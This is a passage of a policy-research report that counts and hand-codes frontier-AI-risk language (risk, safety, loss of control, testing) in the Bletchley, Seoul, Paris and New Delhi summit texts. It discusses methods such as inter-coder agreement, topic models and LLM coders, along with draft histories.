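The rate of "risk" fell partly because the Seoul statement covers more subjects. The ministers' section on safety has 14 hits in 686 words, or 20.4 per 1,000 words, while the rest of the statement, mostly about innovation and inclusivity, has 7.8. *Validating Wordscores* (2017), which re-examined a method for placing party manifestos on a political scale by their vocabulary, recommends analysing only the parts of a document that concern the question. Doing so here would favour Seoul, because Bletchley has no headings and someone would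 have to choose which of its paragraphs count as the safety section. Bletchley's paragraph on frontier AI alone has a rate of 27.6. Whole-text rates avoid that choice, but they fall whenever governments add another subject, even if they keep every word on risk.

### Error bars and redrafted paragraphs

Error bars show how far an estimate from a sample is likely to be from the true figure. The Polish study needed them because it used a check of 480 newspaper articles flagged by a keyword search to judge a much larger number. Its estimate of the share of flagged articles that were on the subject has a margin of about 3 to 4 percentage points either way. A count of a complete declaration has no sampling error, so anyone who applies the same rules to the same copy of the Bletchley Declaration will find 18 hits in 1,135 words.

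The published text is still arguably only one of many that the same governments might have agreed that week. A simple model of this treats each hit as an independent chance event, so the standard deviation is the square root of the number of hits. The 95 per cent range for "risk" is then roughly 8.5 to 23.2 at Bletchley and 7.5 to 18.2 at Seoul, and the difference between the two could easily be chance.

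But hits in a negotiated text aren't independent. The ministers used almost the same phrase, about risk "posed by the design, development, deployment and use" of frontier models, in four sentences. Once officials have agreed on a phrase, they tend to reuse it because new wording can reopen the argument. The ranges therefore have no clear meaning, and printing them would suggest precision the method lacks. Readers learn more from seeing how the result changes under other reasonable rules, as the table shows for false hits.

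Small edits can change the rate substantially in a short text. Deleting Bletchley's paragraph on frontier AI, which has five hits in 181 words, would lower the rate for "risk" from 15.9 to 13.6 per 1,000 words. The Seoul leaders' declaration has only four hits in about 680 words, a rate of 5.9. A single late amendment adding a paragraph like Bletchley's would raise it to 10.5. Replacing one "risks" with "them" would lower the declaration's rate by 1.5 without changing the meaning. For any text under 1,000 words, the rate should appear with the number of hits and the sentences that contain them.

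### Counting in other languages

French can use the single word *sécurité* for "safety and security", which reduces the number of hits. The Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the French text of the Paris Call, does this in its title. Its opening sentence separates the two ideas, with *sûre, sécurisée* where the English has "safe, secure". Titles are not included in the counts, but the same thing can happen in the body of a text. The Seoul ministers used "safety and security" four times, which gives eight hits in English but would give only four in a French translation that used *sécurité* each time.

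French also has a false hit that can't occur in English, because *frontière* means both "frontier" and "border". The second paragraph of the Paris Call says that *modèles d'IA de frontière* cross *les frontières nationales*. A search for the stem returns two hits there, one of them about borders.

In Chinese, the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), argues that this makes technical documents ambiguous and proposes using *anbao* for security. Zhao borrows the rule of thumb that safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. This rule works for a faulty brake or a stolen password, but it helps less when a model gives a terrorist advice on weapons, because an outsider causes that harm by using the system as intended or by tricking it.

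The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so counts of either word in an English translation depend on the translator's choices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The full Chinese title contains *anquan* twice, which CSET translated once as part of "Cybersecurity" and once as "Safety". A search for "safety" finds one hit in the translated title, but a different translator could have produced none. CSET also notes that the standard is mainly about preventing content the Communist Party objects to, so even that hit has little to do with frontier risk.

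Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked at which words appear near "safety" in policy texts from the EU, the United States and China. The word most closely associated with it was "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, "stability" was closest to *anquan*, which they treated as one term for safety and security. They conclude that the three governments use a shared vocabulary for different things. This is probably partly right, but their EU texts include the AI Act, a law that regulates AI partly as a product, so some of the contrast may come from the type of document.

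Words are also harder to count in Chinese, which is written without spaces between them. Guo and Zhang divided the text using software with a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. Different software could produce a different word count, and therefore a different rate from the same hits.

For these reasons, a rate from a Chinese or French text shouldn't appear in the same column as one from an English text. Comparing two Chinese strategies is safer, as long as the researcher uses the same software for both and treats *anquan* as one combined term. Where only translations exist, the same translator should have produced both if possible, and someone who reads the original language should check the hits.

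## Coding sentences by hand and by language model

A search for "safety" can't distinguish sentences in which governments promise to test models from those that explain why testing is useful or recall that governments discussed it last year. For example, it finds one hit in the second sentence of the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration, where the leaders affirm that "safety is a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation" (quoted from the copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada) but name no danger and promise nothing. To separate these uses, a person or a language model has to read each sentence and classify it by written rules, known as a codebook.

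### Family and strength

The codebook used here sorts sentences into three families (severe harm, loss of control and safety testing) and uses a strength score to record how far the governments commit themselves. Most sentences in any AI document belong to no family. A few belong to two and get a separate strength score for each.

| Strength | Label | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | The sentence has nothing to do with the family |
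| 1 | Recalled | It mentions an earlier text, meeting or achievement and adds nothing |
| 2 | Acknowledged as a concern | The signatories say in their own voice that the danger exists or that testing matters |
| 3 | Stated intention | They say they will do something, too vaguely for anyone to check later |
| 4 | Specific commitment | They say who will do what, with a sum, a date or another detail that someone can check |

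Sentences at strengths 3 and 4 are the operative ones.

The opening sentence of the same Seoul annex is an example of strength 1, because it mentions testing only in the title of an older document. In the UK government's copy, the leaders begin by "acknowledging the Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes" from Bletchley, then affirm cooperation on safety science in general.

The Bletchley Declaration's sentence about the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" is coded as severe harm at strength 2. In it, the signatories say the danger exists but don't say what they will do about it.

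An example of strength 3 is the Bletchley agenda item "building respective risk-based policies across our countries to ensure safety", quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). This is a plan, but no country has to adopt any particular policy by any date, so nobody could show that a signatory had failed. The family is harder to decide because the agenda is about frontier risk in general. The coder has to go back to the declaration's paragraph on frontier models, which mentions both catastrophic harm and problems of control, so the sentence counts under both families.

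Strength 4 is easier to find in a national strategy, probably because a government controls its own budget. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulated how Canadians would judge their country's AI strategy, summarises one passage as saying that the government "commits CAD 50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute's work", including evaluations of AI models. An auditor could check the sum and the recipient. A language model wrote this paraphrase, so a coder would still need to confirm those details in the strategy itself.

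### Sentences that fit badly

The New Delhi declaration describes "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as "foundational to building trust", as quoted in Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The codebook needs a rule for sentences like this, and *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state AI committees, has a good one. Its coders counted "there is a risk that individual data is leaked" as a mention of risk, but not "data privacy is important". By that rule, the New Delhi sentence scores 0 for severe harm and loss of control because it names no danger. It doesn't mention testing either. A looser rule would also let in a great many sentences about trust.

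Past achievements are more awkward to score. Later in the annex, the Seoul leaders "commend the collective work to create or expand" government-backed institutions. This sentence describes past work, so it scores 1, lower than a sentence that only expresses worry, even though setting up an institute is worth more than worrying. The scale measures what a text adds, because otherwise governments would get credit at each summit for the same institute. *Conditional Endorsement* separated existing initiatives, new measures and future commitments, and a coder can do the same with an extra column.

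A demand on people other than the signatories scores 2 unless the signatories say they will impose it. Otherwise, a text full of instructions to companies would outscore one in which governments spend money. In the September 2026 call, leaders asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing". Two careful coders could easily disagree about whether the word "mandatory" amounts to saying that the signatories will impose the testing.

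### How far two coders agree

Researchers usually test a codebook by having two people apply it separately and comparing the results. For example, both might read the same 100 sentences and decide only whether each one concerns loss of control.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 12 | 4 |
| **Coder A: no** | 4 | 80 |

They agree on 92 sentences, or 92 per cent. But they would agree on many sentences even if neither had read them. Each coder said yes 16 times, so if both had scattered their answers at random, they would both say yes to 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.6 per cent, and both say no to 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70.6 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore about 73.1 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

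**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa here is (0.920 − 0.731) ÷ (1 − 0.731), or about 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If coder A finds eight sentences about loss of control in a set of 100 and coder B marks all 100 "no", they agree on 92 per cent of the sentences. Chance agreement is also 92 per cent, so kappa is 0. Frontier-risk sentences are likely to be rare in a national strategy, so plain agreement would mostly reflect the coders' ability to recognise sentences that are clearly about other topics, such as broadband.

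When a category is rare, a single sentence can change kappa substantially. If both coders say yes to two sentences and no to 90, and each says yes to a different four of the remaining eight, kappa is 0.29. If they then agree on yes for one of those eight, kappa rises to about 0.42. For a short summit text, it is better to publish the disputed sentences alongside the kappa figure.

For the strength scale, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, because confusing 3 with 4 is a smaller error than confusing 0 with 4. Kappa should be calculated from the codes assigned before the coders discuss their differences. After discussion they will agree on nearly everything, even if they coded the sentences differently on their own.

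### Topic models and embeddings

Hand coding is slow, and there are several automated alternatives. One of them, the topic model, needs no codebook. The older kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), takes a table of how often each word occurs in each document and looks for words that tend to occur together. It produces a list of words for each "topic" and an estimate of each topic's share of each document. The researcher usually chooses the number of topics beforehand and names them afterwards, so a topic called "ethics" is the researcher's interpretation of a word list.

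BERTopic, a newer method, groups texts by meaning more than by shared words. As *Decoding Funded Research* (2025) explains, a language model first turns each text into a long list of numbers. The software then shortens the lists, groups texts whose lists are similar, and picks out the words that distinguish each group. The choice of method can change the result. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026) applied BERTopic and LDA to job advertisements, and "AI Governance" was among the representative themes for BERTopic but not for LDA.

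Researchers have no correct answers to check a topic model against, so they measure whether the words in each topic belong together and read typical texts. This is a weaker test than comparison with hand coding.

Researchers have used these models on AI strategies for years. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes an early study that grouped 12 national strategies with LDA. Guenduez and Mettler (2023) found six common narratives in the AI policies of 33 countries, and each narrative's prominence varied over time. Researchers at George Mason University ran a variant of LDA on documents from 38 countries and got five topics: the economy, contracts and liability, transportation, data and governance, and education and training.

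Frontier risk is not among those five topics, but this is weak evidence that governments ignored it, because topic models pick out the subjects that fill the most pages. A model would probably group five sentences on loss of control in a 60-page strategy into a topic such as "data and governance".

Sentence embeddings are more useful for finding rare material. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents one sentence, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) uses a model that produces 384 numbers per sentence. A researcher can take a known example, such as the Seoul ministers' sentence on models that evade human oversight, and rank every sentence in a strategy by its closeness to that one. A person then reads down the ranking until the relevant sentences run out. This works even when a text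 doesn't use the expected phrase, as with Bletchley's discussion of loss of control.

Embeddings are less useful for scoring strength. "We will test frontier models" and "we recall our discussion of testing frontier models" share a subject and would probably have similar embeddings, although the first scores at least 3 and the second scores 1. Averaging embeddings also hides rare sentences. The study of scientific publishing averaged its sentence embeddings by paragraph and then by country, which is reasonable for comparing research interests, but five sentences about frontier risk in a thousand would barely change the average.

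### Language models as coders

A language model can apply the same codebook as a person. It receives the codebook, the sentence to be coded and the neighbouring sentences, which help it interpret phrases like "such risks". It returns a family and a strength, and asking it to quote the exact words that justify them lets a person check each answer in seconds. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) explains that language models are appealing because training people to apply a detailed scheme consistently is expensive, and older software needed separate training for every new scheme.

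To check the model, people code a sample without seeing its answers. Since two people don't agree perfectly either, it is fairer to compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) makes this comparison. Its three authors and a set of language models coded texts from 13 political science articles using the same instructions. The paper measures agreement among the humans with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two coders.

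Matching the human figure is not quite enough, because one model may make the same mistake in every document, while two people tend to make different ones. If the model scores every "we recognise the importance of" as an intention, it will overstate the strength of all diplomatic texts, and averaging across documents won't remove the error. The check should therefore report the direction of the model's errors.

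If one sentence in 50 concerns frontier risk, a random sample of 200 will contain about four, far too few to show how many the model misses. A better sample draws heavily on sentences that the model or a keyword search has flagged and adds a random batch of unflagged ones.

Results can depend on which model codes the sentences. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), five models scored how closely pairs of AI safety documents matched on a list of activities. Their scores varied widely for content authentication, which means showing where a piece of content came from. They also varied on several activities when one of the two documents was a Canadian research programme's review of its year. So a study needs at least two models and a record of the version and instructions for each. A model has also quite possibly been trained on commentary that describes Bletchley as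 the safety summit. Removing titles and country names before coding reduces the chance that it scores a summit's reputation instead of the sentence.

### What published studies have coded

The largest hand-coded collection is AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators read each document in full and decide which of 77 codes apply anywhere in it. A second person then reviews the coding. When the archive launched in July 2024, it had 168 fully coded documents, of which 140 were US federal laws and regulations or parts of them.

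Two of AGORA's rules limit its use here. Annotators consider only operative text. This makes sense for a law, but it would exclude nearly everything at strengths 1 and 2 in a summit declaration. The code for "evaluation" also covers much more than safety testing. Its sample passage is an instruction to the US Secretary of Defense to set performance objectives.

To test AGORA's reliability, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Agreement on Gwet's AC1 averaged 0.83, and was 0.43 for the worst code. When a category is rare, AC1 corrects for much less chance agreement than kappa does. In the worked example above, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is 0.70, and AC1 is 0.91 even for the coder who never says yes. AGORA's average of 0.83 is respectable, but it isn't equivalent to a kappa of 0.83.

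In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to code over 950 AGORA documents by the 24 risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository. According to CSET, whose staff took part, the team first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents is a small sample for testing 24 categories, since some of the rarer risks may not have appeared in any of them.

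By the spring of 2026, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* covered more than 1,000 documents, most of them American. A systematic validation is still under way, so there is no overall accuracy figure yet. The project reports that the language model tends to code a risk as covered wherever a document contains governance-related language. The model also misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that the MIT AI Risk Initiative told readers not to rely on that category's high ranking. Summit declarations consist largely of governance language, so the model would probably overstate their coverage of risk too.

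*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the project's scores for 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. A document's coverage of a risk is "minimal" if it has at most a few sentences on the risk and no specific measures. "Good" coverage requires explicit measures with clear procedures, which is close to strength 4. The table shows the three categories that overlap with frontier risk and, for comparison, the most frequently mentioned category.

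| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | With good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |

Federal documents mention security, robustness and governance far more often than social or environmental harms, mostly in just a few sentences. Loss of control, the nearest match for the first row, is rare, but how rare is uncertain because even a small error rate can greatly distort a small count. If the model wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of the documents that never mention the risk, about 20 of the 38 flagged documents would be mistakes. The ten with good coverage are probably more reliable, since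 a coder can check whether they describe an actual procedure.

Other studies use similar methods for different questions. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calibrated a model on 91 policies and applied it to 883 AGORA documents, with spot checks against the archive's own tags. *Unmitigated?* (2026) coded 539 documents from large companies. It reports 80 per cent agreement between a model and 86 human decisions about which documents to include, so the figure does not measure how well a model labels risks.

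Research on national strategies is broader and covers frontier risk less. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures* (2026), scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and climate. They report no comparison with human coders. Their four clusters do not follow the usual blocs. China's strategy is grouped with those of India and Japan, and the American one with those of Britain, Brazil and Sweden. None of the eight themes is safety, so removing every sentence on catastrophic risk from a strategy might barely change its position. They also note that the United States would appear elsewhere on their map if its March 2026 legislative recommendations replaced the 2025 Action Plan, which is a good reason to compare documents of the same kind.

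*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which studies the strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, comes closer. Its researchers considered topic models but instead classified the documents on four dimensions, including the prominence of safety and risk. One group of governments, the "Development Champions", presented AI mainly as a source of growth and gave risk limited attention. The unit of analysis is still a government's overall position, so the results can't show whether a particular sentence got weaker.

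No published study appears to have coded all four summit texts sentence by sentence. AGORA includes at least one document from the series, the companies' Seoul commitments, but both its codes and the MIT scores apply to whole documents. Filling this gap would take fairly little work. The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement total under 3,000 words, and two people could code both by hand in an afternoon. Language models are worth using for the national strategies, which contain far more text, much less of it about frontier risk.

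## What the four summit texts say

The four summits produced five main texts, two of them at Seoul, totaling about 5,200 words. The counts and strength scores in this section are this report's own. Only one coder assigned the scores, so they have no kappa figure for inter-coder agreement.

The counts cover only the English body text. They exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories, including the names in the opening sentences of the two Seoul texts. Counts of "risk" include "risks" and "risk-based". The rows marked "cleaned" exclude "risk-based", the names of summits and documents, and uses unrelated to danger from AI. The last three rows use the search lists for severe harm, loss of control and safety testing, and exclude false hits.

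The Bletchley wording comes from the UK government, the wording of both Seoul texts from the Australian government (with the misread letters in "AI" corrected), the Paris wording from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi wording from the Belgrade embassy's copy of the AI Impact Summit declaration. Each cell gives the number of hits, followed by the rate per 1,000 words.

| | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris 2025 | New Delhi |
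|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 656 | 1,712 | 796 | 891 |
| "Risk" | 18 (15.9) | 4 (6.1) | 22 (12.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| "Risk", cleaned | 17 (15.0) | 2 (3.0) | 21 (12.3) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 (10.6) | 8 (12.2) | 20 (11.7) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| "Safety", cleaned | 11 (9.7) | 5 (7.6) | 15 (8.8) | 3 (3.8) | 0 |
| "Frontier" | 8 (7.0) | 2 (3.0) | 13 (7.6) | 0 | 0 |
| "Catastrophic", "severe" and similar | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 9 (5.3) | 0 | 0 |
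| Control wording | 3 (2.6) | 0 | 3 (1.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Testing or evaluation | 4 (3.5) | 0 | 4 (2.3) | 0 | 0 |

### When the words disappeared

The Paris statement of February 2025 contains none of the three families of frontier-risk language, though it still uses "risk" once and "safety" four times. The New Delhi declaration contains none of the three families and neither of those words. Someone who searched only for "safety" would therefore date the disappearance of frontier-risk language a year too late.

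The Paris statement's short length doesn't explain the gap. At the rates in the Seoul ministers' statement, a text of 796 words would have about ten hits for "risk" and seven for the three families together. The Paris statement has one hit for "risk" and none for the three families. Even at the much lower rate in the Seoul leaders' declaration, it would have about five hits for "risk".

The Seoul leaders' declaration complicates the timing, because it also has no hits in the three families. A researcher who used it alone to represent Seoul would conclude that frontier-risk language vanished on 21 May 2024, but the next day ministers agreed the most detailed passages on the subject in the series. The finding that Paris has no hits does not depend on which Seoul text is used.

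The leaders' declaration also has the highest rate for "safety" of all five texts, at 12.2 per 1,000 words before cleaning. Three of its eight hits are in names, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Three more are in the phrase "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity", which works as a slogan for the summit. The other two refer to safety institutes and safety research. The declaration doesn't describe anything unsafe, which is a good reason not to rely on counts of the word "safety".

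A search of the New Delhi text for control wording returns one match, "replication", a stem included to find mentions of models that copy themselves. The table leaves this match out because it refers to the "replication" of successful AI projects in other regions. A broader stem such as "align*" would have produced two false hits in the Paris text, where governments wanted to "align" their governance efforts and take actions "aligned" with sustainable AI.

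### What governments undertook at Bletchley and Seoul

The table gives the strongest statement on frontier risk in each text, on the strength scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (a specific commitment).

| Text | Strongest statement | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Countries will build policies to ensure safety in light of frontier risks | 3 |
| Seoul leaders | They note the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 1 |
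| Seoul ministers | They plan to identify thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | 4 |
| Paris 2025 | They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the pledges made there | 1 |
| New Delhi | None | 0 |

The best-known sentence in the Bletchley declaration, about catastrophic harm, scores only 2. The signatories state their intentions later, using the verb "resolve" four times. Three of those uses directly concern frontier AI: the signatories resolve to cooperate more on its risks, to support an international research network on its safety, and to continue research on the subject.

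These intentions are hard to check. On frontier risks, for example, the countries will work together "to identify, understand and as appropriate act", so a country that never acted could say that action had not been appropriate. The declaration's only date, 2024, is for the next meeting.

The signatories assign the main job in testing to companies, stating that developers of frontier models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. This scores 2 because the demand is on companies rather than governments. In the agenda at the end, the signatories include "tools for safety testing" among the things that their national policies will cover. That scores 3 because they don't specify who will build the tools or when.

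One sentence from the Seoul ministers went further. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

The choice between a 4 and a 3 is close here. The text specifies who will do what and by when, but the deadline applies to an "ambition" and the proposals are only "for consideration", so a strict coder could reasonably choose 3. The case for 4 is that an outsider could check the result. In early February 2025, *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared the plan with a draft of the Paris statement and found no thresholds in the draft.

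The ministers' most alarming sentences, about chemical or biological weapons and about models that evade human oversight, score only 2. The threshold sentence scores higher, although it reads like a work plan. A count of frightening words can miss this kind of difference, but here it happens to agree with the scores because the threshold sentence uses the word "severe" twice.

The ministers also planned to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes and to collaborate on "safety testing guidelines". This plan scores 3 for testing. They named the institutions but gave no date, and they qualified the sharing with "as appropriate".

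The leaders' declaration scores 1 because it doesn't mention testing. In it, the leaders supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and said they would "strive to promote cooperation on safety research". A coder who assumes that supporting an institute means supporting its tests would score that sentence 3. The annex, which is counted separately, lists the "joint creation of evaluations" among the steps the leaders might take together. If the two documents were combined, the leaders' score would rise to 3.

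### What remained in Paris

The Paris statement mentions risk only once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". That promise would score 3 if information integrity were one of the families. The Bletchley signatories had already expressed concern about deceptive content and written that frontier AI might "amplify risks such as disinformation". In Paris, governments kept this part of the Bletchley list but left out the part about catastrophic harm and control.

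Two of the four uses of "safety" are in a sentence where the signatories "commend the role" of the earlier Bletchley and Seoul summits in advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". A third is in a list of subjects for "global reflection", which begins with safety and ends with intellectual property.

The remaining use, in the statement that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", is harder to interpret. Many online platforms use this capitalized phrase as the name of their content moderation teams, and it may well have that meaning here, since the paragraph ends with information integrity. It could also combine the old summit theme with "trust in AI", one of the summit's five topics. Neither reading refers to a danger from frontier models, so the phrase scores 0.

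Those five topics may also explain the low counts. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a procedural note to member states, the Paris summit had a broader scope than the previous two, also covering public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Extra subjects lower the rates, as they did in the Seoul ministers' statement.

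The smaller share of text given to safety explains some of the decline in "risk". The paragraph on trust and safety has only 69 words, or 9 per cent of the statement, while the safety section takes up 40 per cent of the Seoul ministers' text. But the lack of space doesn't explain why the paragraph omits frontier AI, since there was room for a sentence on severe risk. One hit in 69 words is a rate of 14.5 per 1,000, close to Bletchley's, yet the paragraph contains nothing like Bletchley's warning.

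The Paris statement omits two items that the Seoul ministers had tied to the Paris summit, which makes their absence especially informative. The first is the set of threshold proposals, even though France and India, the co-chairs in Paris, had both joined the ministers' plan. The second is an international scientific report on AI safety, which the ministers had asked to see before the summit. The report did appear, but RUSI's commentary describes the organisers as having moved discussion of it to a back room. The omissions therefore show only that governments left these items out of the joint text, not that the work had stopped.

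Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or "government testing of AI systems". The count for testing in the statement is zero, which is consistent with his comment. The closest word is "audit", which appears between transparency and computing power in a list of projects that a new Public Interest AI initiative would support.

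### "Security aspects" in New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration has a 102-word section called "Secure and Trusted AI". It mentions no danger that a coder could assign to a family, but one sentence closely resembles one in the Bletchley declaration. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent", and in 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" remained "important".

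The New Delhi sentence may resemble the Bletchley one by coincidence, since diplomats often write about deepening their understanding. If someone did adapt the Bletchley sentence, they weakened it by changing "risks" to "security aspects" and "especially urgent" to "important", and by removing the mention of actions. The Bletchley sentence scores 2, while the New Delhi sentence scores 0 because "security aspects" could refer to anything from stolen passwords to bioweapons.

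The stock phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" also changed. The Seoul ministers used it five times and the Paris signatories twice, but in New Delhi it became "secure, trustworthy and robust". Negotiators usually reuse wording that everyone has already accepted, and the older phrase was in the title of a UN General Assembly resolution that, as the Seoul leaders noted, countries had adopted by consensus. The omission of "safe" therefore looks more deliberate than accidental, although it doesn't show who made the decision.

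The word that increased most was "voluntary". It does not appear in the Bletchley or Seoul texts, and it appears once in the Paris statement, in the reference to earlier pledges. It appears ten times in the New Delhi text, or 11.2 times per 1,000 words, a higher rate than Bletchley's for "safety". Governments applied it to nearly everything they mentioned, including a charter on access to AI and a network of scientific institutions. In the section on security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", along with technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation".

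None of the earlier summit texts was binding, and the Bletchley signatories created no duty to test models. Bologa, writing for CEPA, was right that the New Delhi declaration creates no "hard expectations around testing, disclosure, or liability", but the same is true of Bletchley. The difference is that governments repeatedly said the New Delhi text was not binding. At Bletchley, they also told developers that they had a strong responsibility to test, and the New Delhi declaration has no equivalent sentence.

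The commitments are weaker on every subject, including risk. The signatories "take note" of something six times and say "we will" once, when they promise to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity. The low score for frontier risk is partly a result of this general caution, since governments that promised so little on job training and scientific research were unlikely to make a specific commitment on loss of control.

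Press summaries can hide such changes. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) describes a draft as a commitment to ensuring that AI is "safe and trustworthy". The closing lines it quotes match the published declaration, so the draft was probably much the same document. Neither the published declaration nor the two EU copies from the week before the summit contain the word "safe", so a researcher who counted words in news reports would have wrongly included it.

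### What the drafts show about timing

The wording on risk and safety in the Paris statement was final at least eleven days before the summit opened. Transformer published a complete draft dated 30 January 2025, which uses "risk" once and "safety" four times, in the same sentences as the final text. Like the final text, the draft does not contain "frontier" or any term from the three families.

Governments could still ask for changes. In early December, EU ministers had authorised the European Commission to negotiate, and the Commission showed drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January. According to the Council of the European Union note, the version submitted on 4 February reflected their feedback. The Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in its register of EU documents, lists written comments from Austria dated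 31 January.

By the evening of 6 February every EU delegation had voted for the text, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy attached the only national statement, reserving its position on joining the Public Interest AI platform because it had too few details. Several of these governments had signed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley. Their votes show that they accepted a text without that warning, but not that they wanted it left out, since any of them might have asked for stronger wording in January and failed to get it.

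The EU's copy of 7 February contains a sentence on mapping AI governance that is not in the final statement. However, the leaked draft of 30 January already has the final wording. Either negotiators added the sentence and then removed it, or two versions were in circulation at the same time. The dates on the drafts don't show which, so the edits may not have been made in date order.

The New Delhi text was also settled early. The draft that the Council of the EU sent to delegations on 10 February 2026 contains two language errors: "in complimentarily with" and "we will work to fostering". Both remain in the version the Council circulated for endorsement later that week. They were corrected before publication, but the substance stayed the same.

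India had expected to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February but had not done so by the following afternoon. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80. The published wording matches the draft from before the summit, so he was most likely waiting for more signatories rather than for agreement on the text.

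The 10 February draft is labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, which may have included the words "risk" and "safety". According to the consultancy briefing, the Trusted AI Commons was once an "AI Safety Commons", which is one sign of such a change. The cleaned count for "safety" would be zero even with the older name, because the rules exclude names.

### Washington's reported conditions

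In a commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh relayed a report in The Times that the United States had stipulated that the Paris statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI, or the United Nations. This is the most specific claim about who shaped the wording. Existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, is close to the catastrophic harm that governments named at Bletchley.

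The published statement doesn't mention existential risk, but that is the only one of these conditions it meets. It refers to the UN General Assembly twice and welcomes both an observatory on AI's energy use and an "international discussion on AI and environment". All of this was already in the draft of 30 January. If Washington did set the conditions, the French hosts ignored two of them. The United States declined to sign the statement.

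Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of an article from The Times, gives a somewhat different list. It reports that the United States had pushed to remove wording about AI being "inclusive" and "sustainable" and about "international frameworks". This list and the one Ó hÉigeartaigh relayed overlap on the environment and, loosely, on international bodies. Only the list he relayed includes existential risk, so that part of the claim is less certain.

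The word "inclusive" appears six times in the Bletchley declaration, which the United States joined under President Biden, and four times in the Paris statement. The rates are almost identical, at 5.3 and 5.0 per 1,000 words, but the US government reacted to the word differently the second time.

The United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration, which contains neither "inclusive" nor "sustainable" and doesn't mention the UN, international frameworks or existential risk. The signatories wrote instead about "broadening access" and "energy efficient" systems, though they did recognise AI's growing demands on natural resources. Apart from that recognition, the text is consistent with both lists of American objections from the year before.

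The comparison suggests that "risk" and "safety" disappeared as part of a wider removal of contested wording that also took out terms unrelated to frontier AI. Although suggestive, it is not evidence that Washington edited the New Delhi text. India may have avoided the disputed words on its own initiative, knowing what had happened in Paris, and it had its own interest in a declaration about access and growth.

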